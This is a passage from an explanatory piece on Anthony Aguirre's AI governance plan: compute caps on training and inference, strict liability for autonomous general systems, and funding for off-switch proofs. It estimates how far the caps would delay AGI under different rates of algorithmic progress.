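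Aguirre also proposes limiting the compute that goes into any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the compute used to run a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, with exemptions for narrow, weak or passive ones. He expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. Under his plan, governments would fund an "Apollo project" to develop security features in chips, mathematical proofs that an off-switch works, and AI tools for science.

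The limits leave room for a large industry. The training limit is about 220 times the pre-training compute of the 50-billion-parameter teacher in the distillation example, and the speed limit would let a model of that size process a billion tokens per second. But the limits would stop the growth in compute that drives many forecasts of AGI. If the best models reach the limit when AGI still needs 100 times as much effective compute, closing that gap would take 4.2 years with only algorithms improving, at 3-fold a year. Without a limit, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and close the gap in 1.7 years, about two and a half years sooner.

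The delay could be much longer if algorithms also improve more slowly in smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. At the slower rate, the remaining hundredfold gain would take over 11 years. The delay could also be shorter, because a limit on compute gives every laboratory a strong incentive to look for more efficient methods. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may make a lower limit necessary, or make compute largely irrelevant as a measure.

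His plan depends on at least the United States and China agreeing to it. If only one of them adopted the limits, AGI would be delayed by no more than that country's lead, much as if a single laboratory had turned to specialised AI. The limits might be easier to enforce than to agree on, since only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

The plan also allows people to combine Tool AI into systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, provided people can monitor and control them. With a strong enough orchestrator, such a system might count as AGI under some definitions. Aguirre suggests forbidding AI that can improve itself autonomously, which would rule out the most direct way for a narrow system to speed up AI research. A programming tool that makes human researchers several times as productive would be much harder to forbid, and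 the algorithms they found with it would make any fixed compute limit less effective.
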